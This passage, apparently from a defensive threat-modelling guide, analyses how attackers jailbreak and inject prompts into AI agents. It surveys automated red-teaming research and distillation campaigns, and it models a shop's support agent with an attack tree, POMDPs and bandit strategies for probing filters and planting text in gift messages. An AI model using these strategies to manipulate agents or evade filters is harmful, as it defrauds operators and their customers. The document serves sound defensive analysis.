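For human attackers, a more natural measure of skill is the time an expert needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert effort on the newer of two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The improvement holds only for certain models and categories of request, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

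Even after a fortyfold rise, several hours of expert work would cost only several hundred euros at an assumed 100 euros an hour. The 14,000 dollars that FAR.AI estimated in 2026 for its most resistant models would buy about 140 hours at a similar rate. An organisation that wanted help with a biological weapon could easily afford either amount.

AISI's result supports the direction of the capability-gap forecast, since attackers of roughly constant skill needed much longer. But the forecast does not apply to an attacker who keeps replacing their model, and AISI put the best open models only four to eight months behind the closed ones. On the median line, an attacker who stays at a score of 60 percent succeeds on about 4 percent of requests against a target at 85 percent, while one who reaches 80 percent succeeds on about 20 percent. Human experts can also work with current models, so it is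 doubtful that their score stays fixed. AI4I's results, the most recent on frontier chat models, fall between these positions. Its open-weight attackers, though weaker than their targets, got past Anthropic's models on 5 to 9 percent of harmful requests in no more than three steps.

### Agents that improve attack methods

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents design the attack method and a separate program carries it out. The researchers gave coding agents, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published methods with their results, and a program that scored each new method under a fixed limit on computation. In each run, an agent proposed a variant, tested it, read the result and tried again about a hundred times. The best method from these runs succeeded on 80 percent of 40 new harmful requests against an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 48 percent for the best existing method.

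In the test, each attack could use 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. An A100 GPU needs about 16 minutes for that at top speed, and somewhat longer in practice. A private individual could carry out this much computation.

Access is the greater obstacle. The methods compute gradients from the target's parameters, so an outsider cannot run them against a closed model. An agent developed methods on three unrelated models, which were then tested on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best one succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier method, but the program still needed that model's parameters to compute each attack. This is a serious concern for the shop only if it runs its agent or filter on open weights.

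Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, with few new ideas. Agents that started with a single older method did much worse, even with internet access. A public library of attacks is therefore part of an attacker's resources, and an analyst can no longer assume that only a specialist can adapt those attacks.

### Recorded campaigns

Reports by developers and governments show what resources some attackers have used. The largest recorded campaigns against AI systems were for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models, but many forbid competitors to do so. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic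 disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba. The most detailed source on AI-run intrusions into other organisations is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

| Campaign | Reported scale | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, distillation | Over 150,000 exchanges | AI system |
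| Moonshot AI, distillation | Over 3.4 million exchanges, hundreds of accounts | AI system |
| MiniMax, distillation | Over 13 million exchanges | AI system |
| Alibaba, distillation, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts | AI system |
| Espionage group linked to Russia | More than 20 organisations targeted | Ordinary software |
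| Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Data of about 200 organisations through one software provider | Ordinary software |

The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 860 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. An operator who expects a determined attacker to stay within an ordinary customer's volume could therefore greatly underestimate the number of exchanges.

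Attackers bought access from proxy services instead of opening all these accounts themselves. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with other customers' requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. The advisory describes systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, teams of developers that share premium subscriptions, and systems that check whether a provider has begun to degrade its answers. The campaigns also adjusted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

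Anthropic competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls against China, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind its figures, but the US agencies make the same accusation and name more developers as victims. A more important limit for threat modelling is that distillation differs from the attacks on the shop. Someone who distils a model wants a great many answers, most of them permitted, and can write the questions in advance. The campaigns are therefore good evidence of how many accounts and queries an organisation can buy, but little evidence of how often an attacker gets past a refusal. The shop does not need an attacker profile with tens of thousands of accounts and millions of queries, though a model developer worried about copying does.

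In the intrusions, attackers used AI to attack mail accounts, cloud services and databases. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks with little human direction. By September 2026, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

The espionage group came closest to the attacker in this threat model. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware, modified and rebuilt any program that was detected, and were designed to continue until none were. This is an iterative-adaptive attack on ordinary software, using whether the malware was detected as feedback.

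A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks, and so paid nothing for model calls. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Anthropic also lists prompt injection against installations of LiteLLM and OpenClaw, two tools for running AI models and agents, among the methods of opportunistic criminals. This suggests that such criminals already look for AI systems to attack, but Anthropic gives no figures.

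According to a separate analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, high-risk attackers now stand out for orchestration, meaning how well they organise AI agents into a working operation, rather than for technical skill. An analyst might therefore give less weight to what an attacker personally knows and more to the software they can set up.

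The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a series of warnings in autumn 2026, all about ordinary software. On 3 November its chief executive spoke of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in step with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By the time the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* three weeks later, it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

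NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* went further on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built for hacking tests, which had no deliberately planted flaw. This was a test of ability, not a recorded attack.

### Worst-case and observed attackers

Researchers disagree about whether a threat model should describe the worst possible attacker or the ones that defenders meet in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, while academic papers concentrate on elaborate algorithms. They wanted threat models to be precise and to account for the attacker's costs. In Gilmer and colleagues' example, the man who crops an illegally streamed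 boxing match is using a simple tactic of this kind.

Most of the recorded intrusions support them, because even attackers with AI used stolen passwords, deceptive emails and known flaws. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals fundamentally. Defences against gradient attacks would have stopped none of the thefts in the table.

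The first reply is that defenders record only the attacks they notice, so a patient attacker who blends in with ordinary customers will be missing from the evidence. The second is that what attackers do depends on the effort, skill and money it takes. Someone who had to rewrite malware by hand after every detection would soon have given up, whereas the espionage group could leave the work to its agents. Claudini's agents compute gradients for people who may not know how, and training Slingshot cost about as much as a few hours of a consultant's time.

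The resources to assume depend largely on whether automation will lead attackers to adopt elaborate methods or only let them repeat simple ones more often. The NCSC's observations so far suggest repetition, as do the distillation campaigns, which consisted largely of ordinary questions in enormous numbers. This evidence supports Apruzzese and colleagues on technique, but it does not support assuming a small query budget, because repetition has become easy. A threat model based on observed attackers should therefore assume simple methods but many attempts.

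An analyst can also estimate the cost of an elaborate attack instead of arguing about whether anyone would try it. If the cost is below what the attacker stands to gain, the attack belongs in at least one profile, even if nobody has recorded it. If the cost is far above the gain, the analyst can leave the attack out and note the date, since the estimate may soon be out of date. Panfilov and colleagues advise operators to test deployed systems again whenever a substantially stronger open model appears.

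### Two profiles for the support agent

The shop bases one attacker profile on what it sees every week and another on what an organised group could afford. It assumes that a model call and an email together cost 5 cents.

| Resource | Opportunist | Fraud group |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One refund of up to 100 euros | Up to 20 refunds, 2,000 euros in all |
| Orders and accounts | 1 order, 2 accounts | 20 orders, 20 accounts |
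| Time | 10 days | 30 days |
| Mails | 2 per account per day, 40 in all | 1 per account per day, 600 in all |
| Money at risk | 2 euros | 930 euros |
| Computing power | None beyond the model calls | 150 hours on a rented chip |
| Attacking model | A rented chat model with no special training | A strong open-weight model trained on a copy of the agent |

The opportunist is a customer who wants to keep a purchase and get the money back. From a second account, the customer cannot ask about the first account's order, but can send trial mails to find out what the filter diverts. Forty mails cost 2 euros, so the customer's patience limits the number of attempts more than money does.

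The clerk's workload limits how many mails the group can send. The clerk usually gets 20 tickets a day and can handle 60. If the filter diverts 90 percent of the group's mails to the clerk, sending 20 a day adds 18 tickets, which the clerk can manage. Sending 50 a day would bring the total to 65, and the growing backlog would soon make the clerk suspicious.

Model calls are the group's smallest expense. The group has to buy something before it can ask for a refund, and the shop assumes that goods bought for 100 euros lose 30 euros on resale. Twenty orders therefore cost 600 euros, training costs 300 and the mails cost 30. The group needs ten refunds to make a profit, or seven without the training. Even if all 20 succeed, it earns only 1,070 euros for a month's work. Training makes more sense if the group can use the same attacking model against other shops with similar agents, so the shop's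 risk depends partly on how common its set-up is.

Neither limit on mails suits an attacker who wants to block the service. Blocking it takes about 200 suspicious mails a day for a week, or 1,400 mails. The attacker doesn't need to hide, write well, use a language model, buy anything or read the replies. The shop lists this goal separately, with a high volume and no skill required, and expects the attacker to be a rival or an extortionist rather than someone seeking a refund.

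## Representing a multi-step strategy

The fraud group's profile allows 600 mails and 20 orders in 30 days, but it does not specify what the group would do first or how it would react to a refusal. The analyst has to write down a strategy that covers these choices. The available representations of a strategy differ in what they can express and in how many numbers the analyst has to supply.

### Attack trees and staged lists

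An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and splits it into smaller ones. At some nodes any one branch is enough, while at others the attacker needs all of them. The leaves are individual actions, and the analyst can attach a cost to each. The security engineer Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. For an undeserved refund at the shop, the tree looks like this:

- **Undeserved refund** (any one route)
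  - **Mail** (every step)
    - Write a mail that the filter lets through
    - Get the agent to accept a false claim
  - **Gift message** (every step)
    - Place an order with text planted in the gift message
    - Write to the shop, so that the agent looks up the order
    - Get the agent to act on the planted text
  - **Delivery note** (every step)
    - Win over a courier driver
    - Have the driver plant text in a delivery note
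    - Get the agent to look up the order and act on the text

Someone who knows the shop could draw this tree in an afternoon. Adding up the costs along each branch shows that mail is by far the cheapest route, at 5 cents an attempt compared with about 30 euros for a 100-euro order that the attacker resells. All three routes end in a call to the refund tool, so a limit on that tool affects each of them. A stricter mail filter would do little to stop an attack through the gift message, because the accompanying mail can be ordinary.

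An analyst who does not know which actions to put in the tree can start from a catalogue. The best known for AI systems is ATLAS, maintained by the US research non-profit MITRE. It groups attackers' actions by tactic, the attacker's aim at that stage, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration, and lists techniques under each, such as prompt injection. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies in version 5.1.0 of November 2025, and dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026. The current totals are probably higher, since MITRE was still expanding the catalogue in May, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique, which helps an analyst separate observed attacks from possible ones. MITRE's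 *Updates* (2025) explains that "feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in research.

A staged list can also describe incidents. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on the agent software OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques, drew them as a flow, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers depend on. The flow shows the order of events but not what the attackers would have done if a step had failed.

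Trees have the same limitation, and it can distort probability estimates. In the earlier example of three mail filters and three wordings, an analyst might give each wording a one-third chance and treat the leaves as independent, as simple tree calculations do. This gives a 56 percent chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. The correct figure is 67 percent if the attacker chooses both wordings in advance, because when one wording fails, the others become more likely to work. It is 100 percent if the attacker reads the first reply before choosing the second wording.

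The analyst can represent a multi-step strategy more compactly by recording what the attacker currently believes. If the analyst instead added separate branches for "second mail after an automatic note" and "second mail after a refusal", the number of branches would double with every further mail.

### Decision processes with hidden facts

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes someone who acts repeatedly without seeing everything that matters. It has these parts:

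- **Hidden states, S:** the possible facts about the target, such as the filter's setting.
- **Actions, A:** what the attacker can do, including probing and giving up.
- **Observations, O:** what the attacker may see afterwards.
- **Transitions, T(s′ | s, a):** the probability that action a changes state s into s′.
- **Observation probabilities, Z(o | s′, a):** the probability of seeing o after action a has led to s′.
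- **Reward, R(s, a):** the gain or loss from action a in state s.
- **Starting belief, b₀:** the attacker's initial probability for each state.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. Most versions also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

After each action, the attacker updates the belief b in two steps. The first allows for changes in the target, and the second takes account of the observation:

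b̄(s′) = sum over s of T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × b̄(s′) / [sum over all states u of Z(o | u, a) × b̄(u)].

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, restate the classical result that makes this useful: the belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best next action. The attacker's policy can therefore depend on a few probabilities instead of on 200 mails and their replies. The value of a belief, when the attacker plays as well as possible from then on, is

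V(b) = maximum over a of [ r(b, a) + γ × sum over o of P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ],

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and b′ is the belief after seeing o. The last term is the reason an attacker may pay for a probe that earns nothing in itself.

The model's size makes it difficult to solve, since six yes-or-no facts about the target produce 64 hidden states and 20 produce over a million. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that finding the exact best policy is PSPACE-hard even for a limited number of steps, so nobody expects a fast general method. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case. Approximate methods, many of which simulate possible futures and keep the promising ones, still need the transition and observation probabilities, for which an analyst rarely has good data.

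### When a probe is worth its cost

In an example small enough to solve by hand, a weakness is present with probability 0.2. An attack has a reward of 20 if the weakness is present and −5 if it is not. Each probe has a reward of −0.5 and gives the right answer 85 percent of the time, whether or not the weakness is present. The attacker can stop at any point, and later rewards count in full.

Attacking immediately has an expected value of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. The probability of a positive probe is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.29, and a positive result raises the attacker's belief from 0.2 to 0.17 / 0.29, or about 0.59.

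| When the attacker decides | Belief that the weakness is there | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| Before any probe | 0.20 | 0 |
| After a positive probe | 0.59 | 9.7 |
| After a negative probe | 0.04 | −3.9 |

The attacker should therefore attack after a positive result and stop after a negative one. This plan is worth 0.29 × 9.7 − 0.5, or about 2.3. The probe makes a previously worthless attack profitable without changing the target.

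If the attacker can probe repeatedly and the errors are independent, the opportunity is worth slightly more, about 2.5. After one positive result, the attacker does better to probe again than to attack, because a second positive raises the belief to 0.89. But independence is a strong assumption. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same mail, the attacker learns nothing from sending that mail again.

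A probe can be worthwhile even when its feedback is unreliable. If the feedback is right with probability a, one probe adds 8a − 4 to the attacker's expected payoff before subtracting its cost. At a cost of 0.5, the probe is worthwhile whenever a exceeds about 56 percent. To make the 85 percent probe unprofitable, a defender would have to raise its cost above 2.8, more than five times the original.

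The payoffs come from a simulated network that Chattopadhayay and Halder used to test whether language models plan in this way. (Their probe gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, rather than the 15 percent in the example.) They compared three versions of an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model. One saw only the latest observation, another kept notes on its beliefs in ordinary language, and the third received exact probabilities from a separate program.

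The first test was a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives a hint that is right 85 percent of the time. The agents that did not use probabilities opened a door after a single hint and chose correctly in 32 of 40 games. The agent that used probabilities listened more often and chose correctly in 38.

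On the simulated network, which had six machines and 64 hidden states, the exact belief did not clearly improve returns. The agent that kept notes had the highest average return, but with 40 runs each, the differences could easily be due to chance. An analyst should therefore treat the best policy in a decision process as an upper limit on what an attacker with those options could achieve. A real attacking program may fall well short of it.

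An attacker does not have to calculate probabilities. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) define the state as the attacker's goal and the full conversation so far. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose the next message, rewarding it whenever a conversation ended in a jailbreak. During training, the model explored several possible messages at each turn and dropped branches that went off topic.

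It practised against a target with only 1 billion parameters, but in conversations of up to five turns with 12 other models, it succeeded on an average of 81.5 percent of 200 harmful requests, with results for individual models between 53.5 and 90 percent. It transferred much better than Slingshot did against agents with tools. With this approach, the analyst does not have to list hidden facts, but cannot tell from the success rate which reply helped the attacker or estimate what would happen if the operator changed that reply.

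### DREAM's attack chains

The most ambitious attempt to apply the decision-process model to agents is from December 2025. Lu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, a paper they later revised, built an attacking program that moves between different systems and uses what it finds in one against another. It draws on a library of 1,986 basic attacks in 349 digital environments, such as a retail fraud system or a genetics database. Language models wrote these attacks in three roles:

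- A **scout** looks for information, such as a list of user accounts.
- A **seeder** changes something in the target to prepare a later attack.
- An **exploiter** tries to do the actual damage. Nearly two thirds of the library consists of exploiter attacks.

The program stores the names, account numbers and passwords it finds in a knowledge graph, which serves as its belief state. At each step, it retrieves 20 to 30 candidate attacks and scores them. An attack scores well if it has worked before, if the program already has the information the attack requires, and if it gives access to a new environment. When an attack fails, the program returns to an earlier point and tries something else.

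Order matters because a later step can depend on information obtained in an earlier one. In one successful chain, the attacker asked a medical system for a list of patients, supposedly for an audit, and three steps later used a patient number from that list to have genetic data deleted. In an unsuccessful chain, the attacker obtained employee numbers and cut off one employee's remote access, but the remaining eight attempts failed because the next systems required a face scan or fingerprint. An attack tree could show either chain afterwards, but DREAM's program had to find out which information would be useful where.

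The knowledge graph falls short of a full belief state, however, because it stores discovered facts without probabilities and does not change when a step fails. In the worked example, a negative probe reduced the belief from 0.20 to 0.04 and kept the attacker from an attempt that was not worth making. DREAM's program backtracks after a refusal but does not record the evidence the refusal provides about the target. DREAM may therefore understate what an attacker who learns from failure could do.

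Lu and colleagues report that over 68 percent of long chains got past the defences of 12 agents, but this figure is more likely to describe individual steps than chains. Their appendix defines the attack success rate as the share of individual steps that succeed, and these rates average 67.5 percent, ranging from 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83 percent for Qwen3-235B. If each step succeeded 68 percent of the time independently, only about 15 percent of five-step chains would succeed without a failed step, though the true share is probably higher because the program can retry.

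The other headline result, that five-step chains are 4.8 times as severe as static tests suggest, also depends on the comparison. The severity score adds up the rewards of the steps, so longer chains tend to score higher. The figure is consistent with a baseline that grows by 19 percent per step and reaches only 2.4 after five, whereas five equally serious steps would add up to 5 before discounting. Chains that failed early were also counted at the length they had reached, so the five-step group contains the most successful ones. Damage seems to grow with length, and it grew faster when a more capable model planned the attack, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

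### Is sudden success derived or assumed?

Lu and colleagues also offer a theory of why long chains work. Suppose a harmful goal requires I bits of malicious content. A single message must contain all of it. An attacker who spreads it over n steps needs only I / n bits per step and may stay below a filter's threshold. This part is plausible for a filter that judges each step alone. It also agrees with the results of Glukhov and colleagues and of Kothamasu and colleagues, whose attackers did better with divided tasks.

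The theory then claims that the chance of success stays near zero while the attacker gathers information and jumps once there is enough. The formula is

P(success) = (ωK)ᵏ / (Ωᵏ + (ωK)ᵏ).

In Lu and colleagues' formula for the attacker's chance of success, K is the information gathered so far, ω is how efficiently the attacker uses it, Ω is the strength of the defence, and k determines how steep the curve is. With k = 1, an attacker at half the barrier succeeds 33 percent of the time and one at twice the barrier 67 percent, so there is no jump. With k = 10, those rates become 0.1 and 99.9 percent. The suddenness therefore comes entirely from the choice of k. Lu and colleagues assume the formula rather than deriving it from the decision process or fitting it to their results.

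Information gathered is also a poor measure of progress. In the worked example, a positive probe raises the attacker's uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.98 bits, because it moves their belief from 0.20 to 0.59, which is closer to an even chance. Yet the attack is now worth 9.7 instead of nothing. A probe reduces uncertainty on average, but the individual result that leads to an attack can increase it.

Some attacks certainly succeed suddenly. In the return-number example, a single reply is enough because anyone with the number gets a refund. An analyst can write this rule directly into the decision process, and a general curve adds nothing to it.

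### Choosing among known methods

Many attackers face the simpler problem of finding out which of their known methods work on a particular target. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The attacker has to balance exploring methods that might work well against exploiting the one that has worked best so far.

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, compared three common rules for striking this balance:

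- **Epsilon-greedy** uses the best method so far, but picks one at random in a fixed share of attempts.
- **Upper confidence bound (UCB)** adds a bonus to the success rate of methods that the attacker has seldom tried.
- **Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution over each method's success rate, draws a random value from each, and uses the method with the highest draw.

The UCB score for method i is mᵢ + c × √(ln n / nᵢ), where mᵢ is its success rate so far, nᵢ the number of times the attacker has tried it, n the total number of attempts and c a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the attacker has made 100 attempts. A method that worked in 50 percent of 80 attempts scores 0.74, and one that worked in 40 percent of 20 attempts scores 0.88. The attacker picks the second, because its true rate is still uncertain and could be higher.

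Horal and colleagues used seven methods for getting a coding assistant to produce malicious code or explanations. They rotated through all seven for 200 conversations, then either kept rotating or applied one of the three rules for another 200.

| Target | Fixed rotation | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29% | 57% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
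| Amazon Nova Pro | 80% | 85% | 87.5% | 87% |

Learning from feedback more than doubled the attacker's success rate against Claude, where it helped the attacker avoid methods that did not work. It made little difference against Llama, because nearly every method worked. The benefit of feedback in a bandit model depends on how much the methods differ in effectiveness. Each figure is based on 200 conversations, so the gap between UCB and Thompson sampling on Claude may be due to chance.

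The attackers also competed in a live competition in which other teams improved their defences between rounds. Their success rate rose from 27.8 to 34.9 percent when they added the planner, but they also added three new methods in that round. In the third round the rate fell to 12.3 percent, which they attribute partly to stronger defenders. A standard bandit model assumes that each method's success rate stays constant, so an attacker who relies on it can keep favouring a method the defender has already blocked.

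*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) measured how quickly attackers' old knowledge becomes outdated. Its attackers chose from 30 fixed jailbreaks and had five attempts at each harmful request. They began with each jailbreak's success rate from earlier tests on other requests. Some followed the ranking these rates gave, some used Thompson sampling to revise it after each request, and others asked a language model to rank the jailbreaks for the request at hand, with or without feedback from earlier requests. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one of the five attempts succeeded against GPT-5.2.

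| Defence | Old ranking | Thompson sampling | Language-model ranking | Language-model ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 77.6% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Backtranslation | 62.0% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 51.0% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama Guard | 19.0% | 25.4% | 28.0% | 34.6% |

Backtranslation tries to reconstruct the request behind a suspicious exchange, SmoothLLM checks whether the model answers altered copies of the input consistently, and Llama Guard is a filter. Without a defence, the old ranking worked nearly as well as any alternative. Feedback helped most against Llama Guard, which changed the ranking so much that the method previously ranked first fell out of the top ten. When the attackers started with no data on success rates, Thompson sampling succeeded on 64 percent of requests against the undefended model, compared with 19 percent for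 a random order.

Exploration can make the first attempt less likely to succeed. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the old ranking was already excellent, Thompson sampling lowered the first-attempt success rate from 92 to 86 percent. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, found a similar trade-off with ten styles of attack. Against GPT-4o, UCB succeeded less often than epsilon-greedy on the first attempt (29.8 versus 36.6 percent) but more often within ten attempts (93.3 versus 85.6 percent). They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which probably inflates all four figures. An analyst should therefore assume that a courier with one delivery note uses the method with the best record, while a customer with 40 mails has enough attempts to experiment.

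The bandit model cannot represent the value of a pure probe, which comes only from the attacks that follow it. If the options in the worked example were "probe" and "attack", a bandit rule would learn that probing always loses 0.5 and that attacking gains nothing on average. It would settle on attacking and miss the 2.3 that comes from probing first and then attacking. For the same reason, it cannot represent DREAM's scouts and seeders, whose attacks produce a gain only through later ones.

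### Memory carried between campaigns

The scheduling study's attackers learned success rates from one request to the next, and *PLAGUE* (2025) extends this idea to whole plans. Its attacking program plans a conversation, builds up a harmless-looking context over one or more turns, and then tries to obtain the harmful answer, all within six messages to the target. If it succeeds, it stores the plan with the goal. When it receives a new goal, it looks up one or two plans that worked for similar goals and uses them as examples.

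The researchers added the program's features one at a time, which roughly isolates the memory's contribution. Adding the memory raised a graded harmfulness score for the answers from 0.773 to 0.814 against OpenAI's o3 and from 0.431 to 0.465 against Claude Opus 4.1. On a stricter yes-or-no measure, success rose from 58.2 to 66.2 percent against o3 but only from 31.0 to 31.8 percent against Opus. The researchers supplied the library's first two plans, so some of the gain may come from having examples at all.

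Learning within a conversation helped the attacker more than PLAGUE's memory did. The memory added about 0.04 to the graded score against both o3 and Opus. Reflection, in which the program reviews each failed message, added 0.149 against o3, and the ability to erase a refused message from the conversation and try again added 0.174 against Opus. These are old models, and a longer-lived memory might help more, but the results give no reason to treat memory as the attacker's main advantage.

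In a decision process, memory determines the starting belief b₀ and the list of available actions. An attacker who has robbed two shops that run the same agent starts at the third with a much higher belief that a certain trick works. The analyst should therefore set b₀ for an attacker who has met similar systems. If the shop then changes its filter, that belief may mislead the attacker for a while, as the old ranking did under Llama Guard.

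### How much detail is enough

| Representation | What it can express | What it leaves out | What the analyst has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Separate attempts | Any reaction to replies | Test inputs |
| Tree or staged list | Alternative routes, necessary steps, costs | Learning, retries, changes of plan | Routes and rough costs |
| Bandit | Learning which method works | Probes, and steps that make others possible | A list of methods and a success rate for each |
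| Decision process | All of the above | A defender who chooses responses, which requires a game | Hidden facts, and probabilities for replies and changes |

A tree is a sensible starting point in every case because it reveals routes the analyst might otherwise forget. A fixed list is then enough for any route where the attacker sees no replies, such as the shop's delivery notes, as long as the list includes complete sequences for attacks where one step sets up another.

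A bandit model suits an attacker whose attempts are self-contained and whose failures set it back little. The shop's opportunist fits, since a refused mail loses the attacker almost nothing and also serves as a probe. The analyst only needs to test a dozen or so kinds of false claim and record how often each one works. The analyst can also use these rates to estimate how long the attacker needs for a first success.

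Modelling an attack as a decision process is worth the extra work when a low-effort action reveals whether a high-effort one will succeed, when one step makes another possible, or when a failure has lasting consequences. For example, someone looking for another customer's address has to find a valid order number before asking about the delivery. A first model usually needs only two or three hidden facts. The analyst can then vary the uncertain probabilities and add detail only if the attacker's best choice changes.

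### The fraud group as a decision process

In the tree, the gift message is one route with three steps. The tree cannot show how a group with 20 orders would spread its risk, so the shop also models this route as a small decision process. The payoffs are based on the earlier assumption that goods lose 30 percent of their price on resale, and they leave out the few cents each mail costs.

| Part | At the shop |
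|---|---|
| Hidden state | The agent is susceptible to the group's planted text, or it is not |
| Actions | Place a 5-euro test order, place a 100-euro order, or stop |
| Observation | The refund arrives or does not |
| Transition | An update to the agent may remove the weakness |
| Reward, large order | 70 euros with a refund, −30 without |
| Reward, test order | 3.50 euros with a refund, −1.50 without |
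| Starting belief | 0.2 that the agent is susceptible |

The shop assumes that a susceptible agent pays 80 percent of these claims and that any other agent, which sometimes accepts an ordinary lie, pays 10 percent. If b is the probability the group assigns to the agent being susceptible, a large order is worth 70b − 20 euros on average. The group should place one only if b is above about 0.29, unless it also values what it would learn from the order.

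At the starting belief of 0.2, a large order loses 6 euros on average, so a group that placed all 20 without looking at the results would expect to lose 120 euros. Suppose the group places a test order first. The refund arrives with probability 0.24 and raises the belief to 0.67, which makes each large order worth about 27 euros. If the group places the other 19 orders only if the refund arrives, it can expect to gain about 121 euros overall.

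Most of this gain comes from being able to stop. A group that started with a large order and continued only if it got the refund would still expect to earn about 116 euros. Neither plan has the group stop after several later failures, as a sensible group would, so the best strategy earns at least as much as either.

The transition accounts for changes to the agent. If an update removes the weakness with probability 0.1 each week, a belief of 0.67 falls to 0.60 after one week without new evidence, and the value of a large order falls from 27 euros to 22. A group that has found a weakness therefore has a reason to place its orders quickly.

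The result depends heavily on the starting belief. At 0.05 instead of 0.2, the plan with the test order earns only about 1 euro. Even at 0.2, it does not cover the group's 300 euros of training costs. The shop can improve its estimate by planting text in its own test orders and counting how often the agent obeys. It can also search its log for a small undeserved refund followed within days by a run of large orders with similar gift messages, a pattern the tree did not suggest.

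## Calculating the chance of success over many attempts

The shop's model of the fraud group assumes that a susceptible agent pays 80 percent of the group's claims. On most routes, a single attempt has a much smaller chance, and the analyst has to work out what that chance amounts to over 40 or 600 mails. The simplest calculation assumes that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p and that no attempt affects another. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

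ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the attacker has a 9.6 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63 percent chance within 100, and is almost certain to succeed within 1,000.

### Why one average rate misleads

In this formula, p is the chance that one attempt at a particular goal succeeds, but most published success rates are averages over many goals. For an average success rate of 1 percent per attempt, the table shows how often attackers would reach a goal if all goals were equally easy, if success rates across goals followed a Beta distribution, or if attempts succeeded 10 percent of the time on one goal in ten and never on the rest.

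| Attempts per goal | All equally easy | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | One in ten at 10%, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 10% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 37% | 10% |

A Beta distribution describes how a probability varies between 0 and 1. Its parameters, α and β, give it a mean of α / (α + β). Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), each attempt has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success for about two thirds of the goals, while a few goals are easy. A test with ten attempts per goal would hardly distinguish this case from the one in the last column, yet at 1,000 attempts the two differ almost fourfold.

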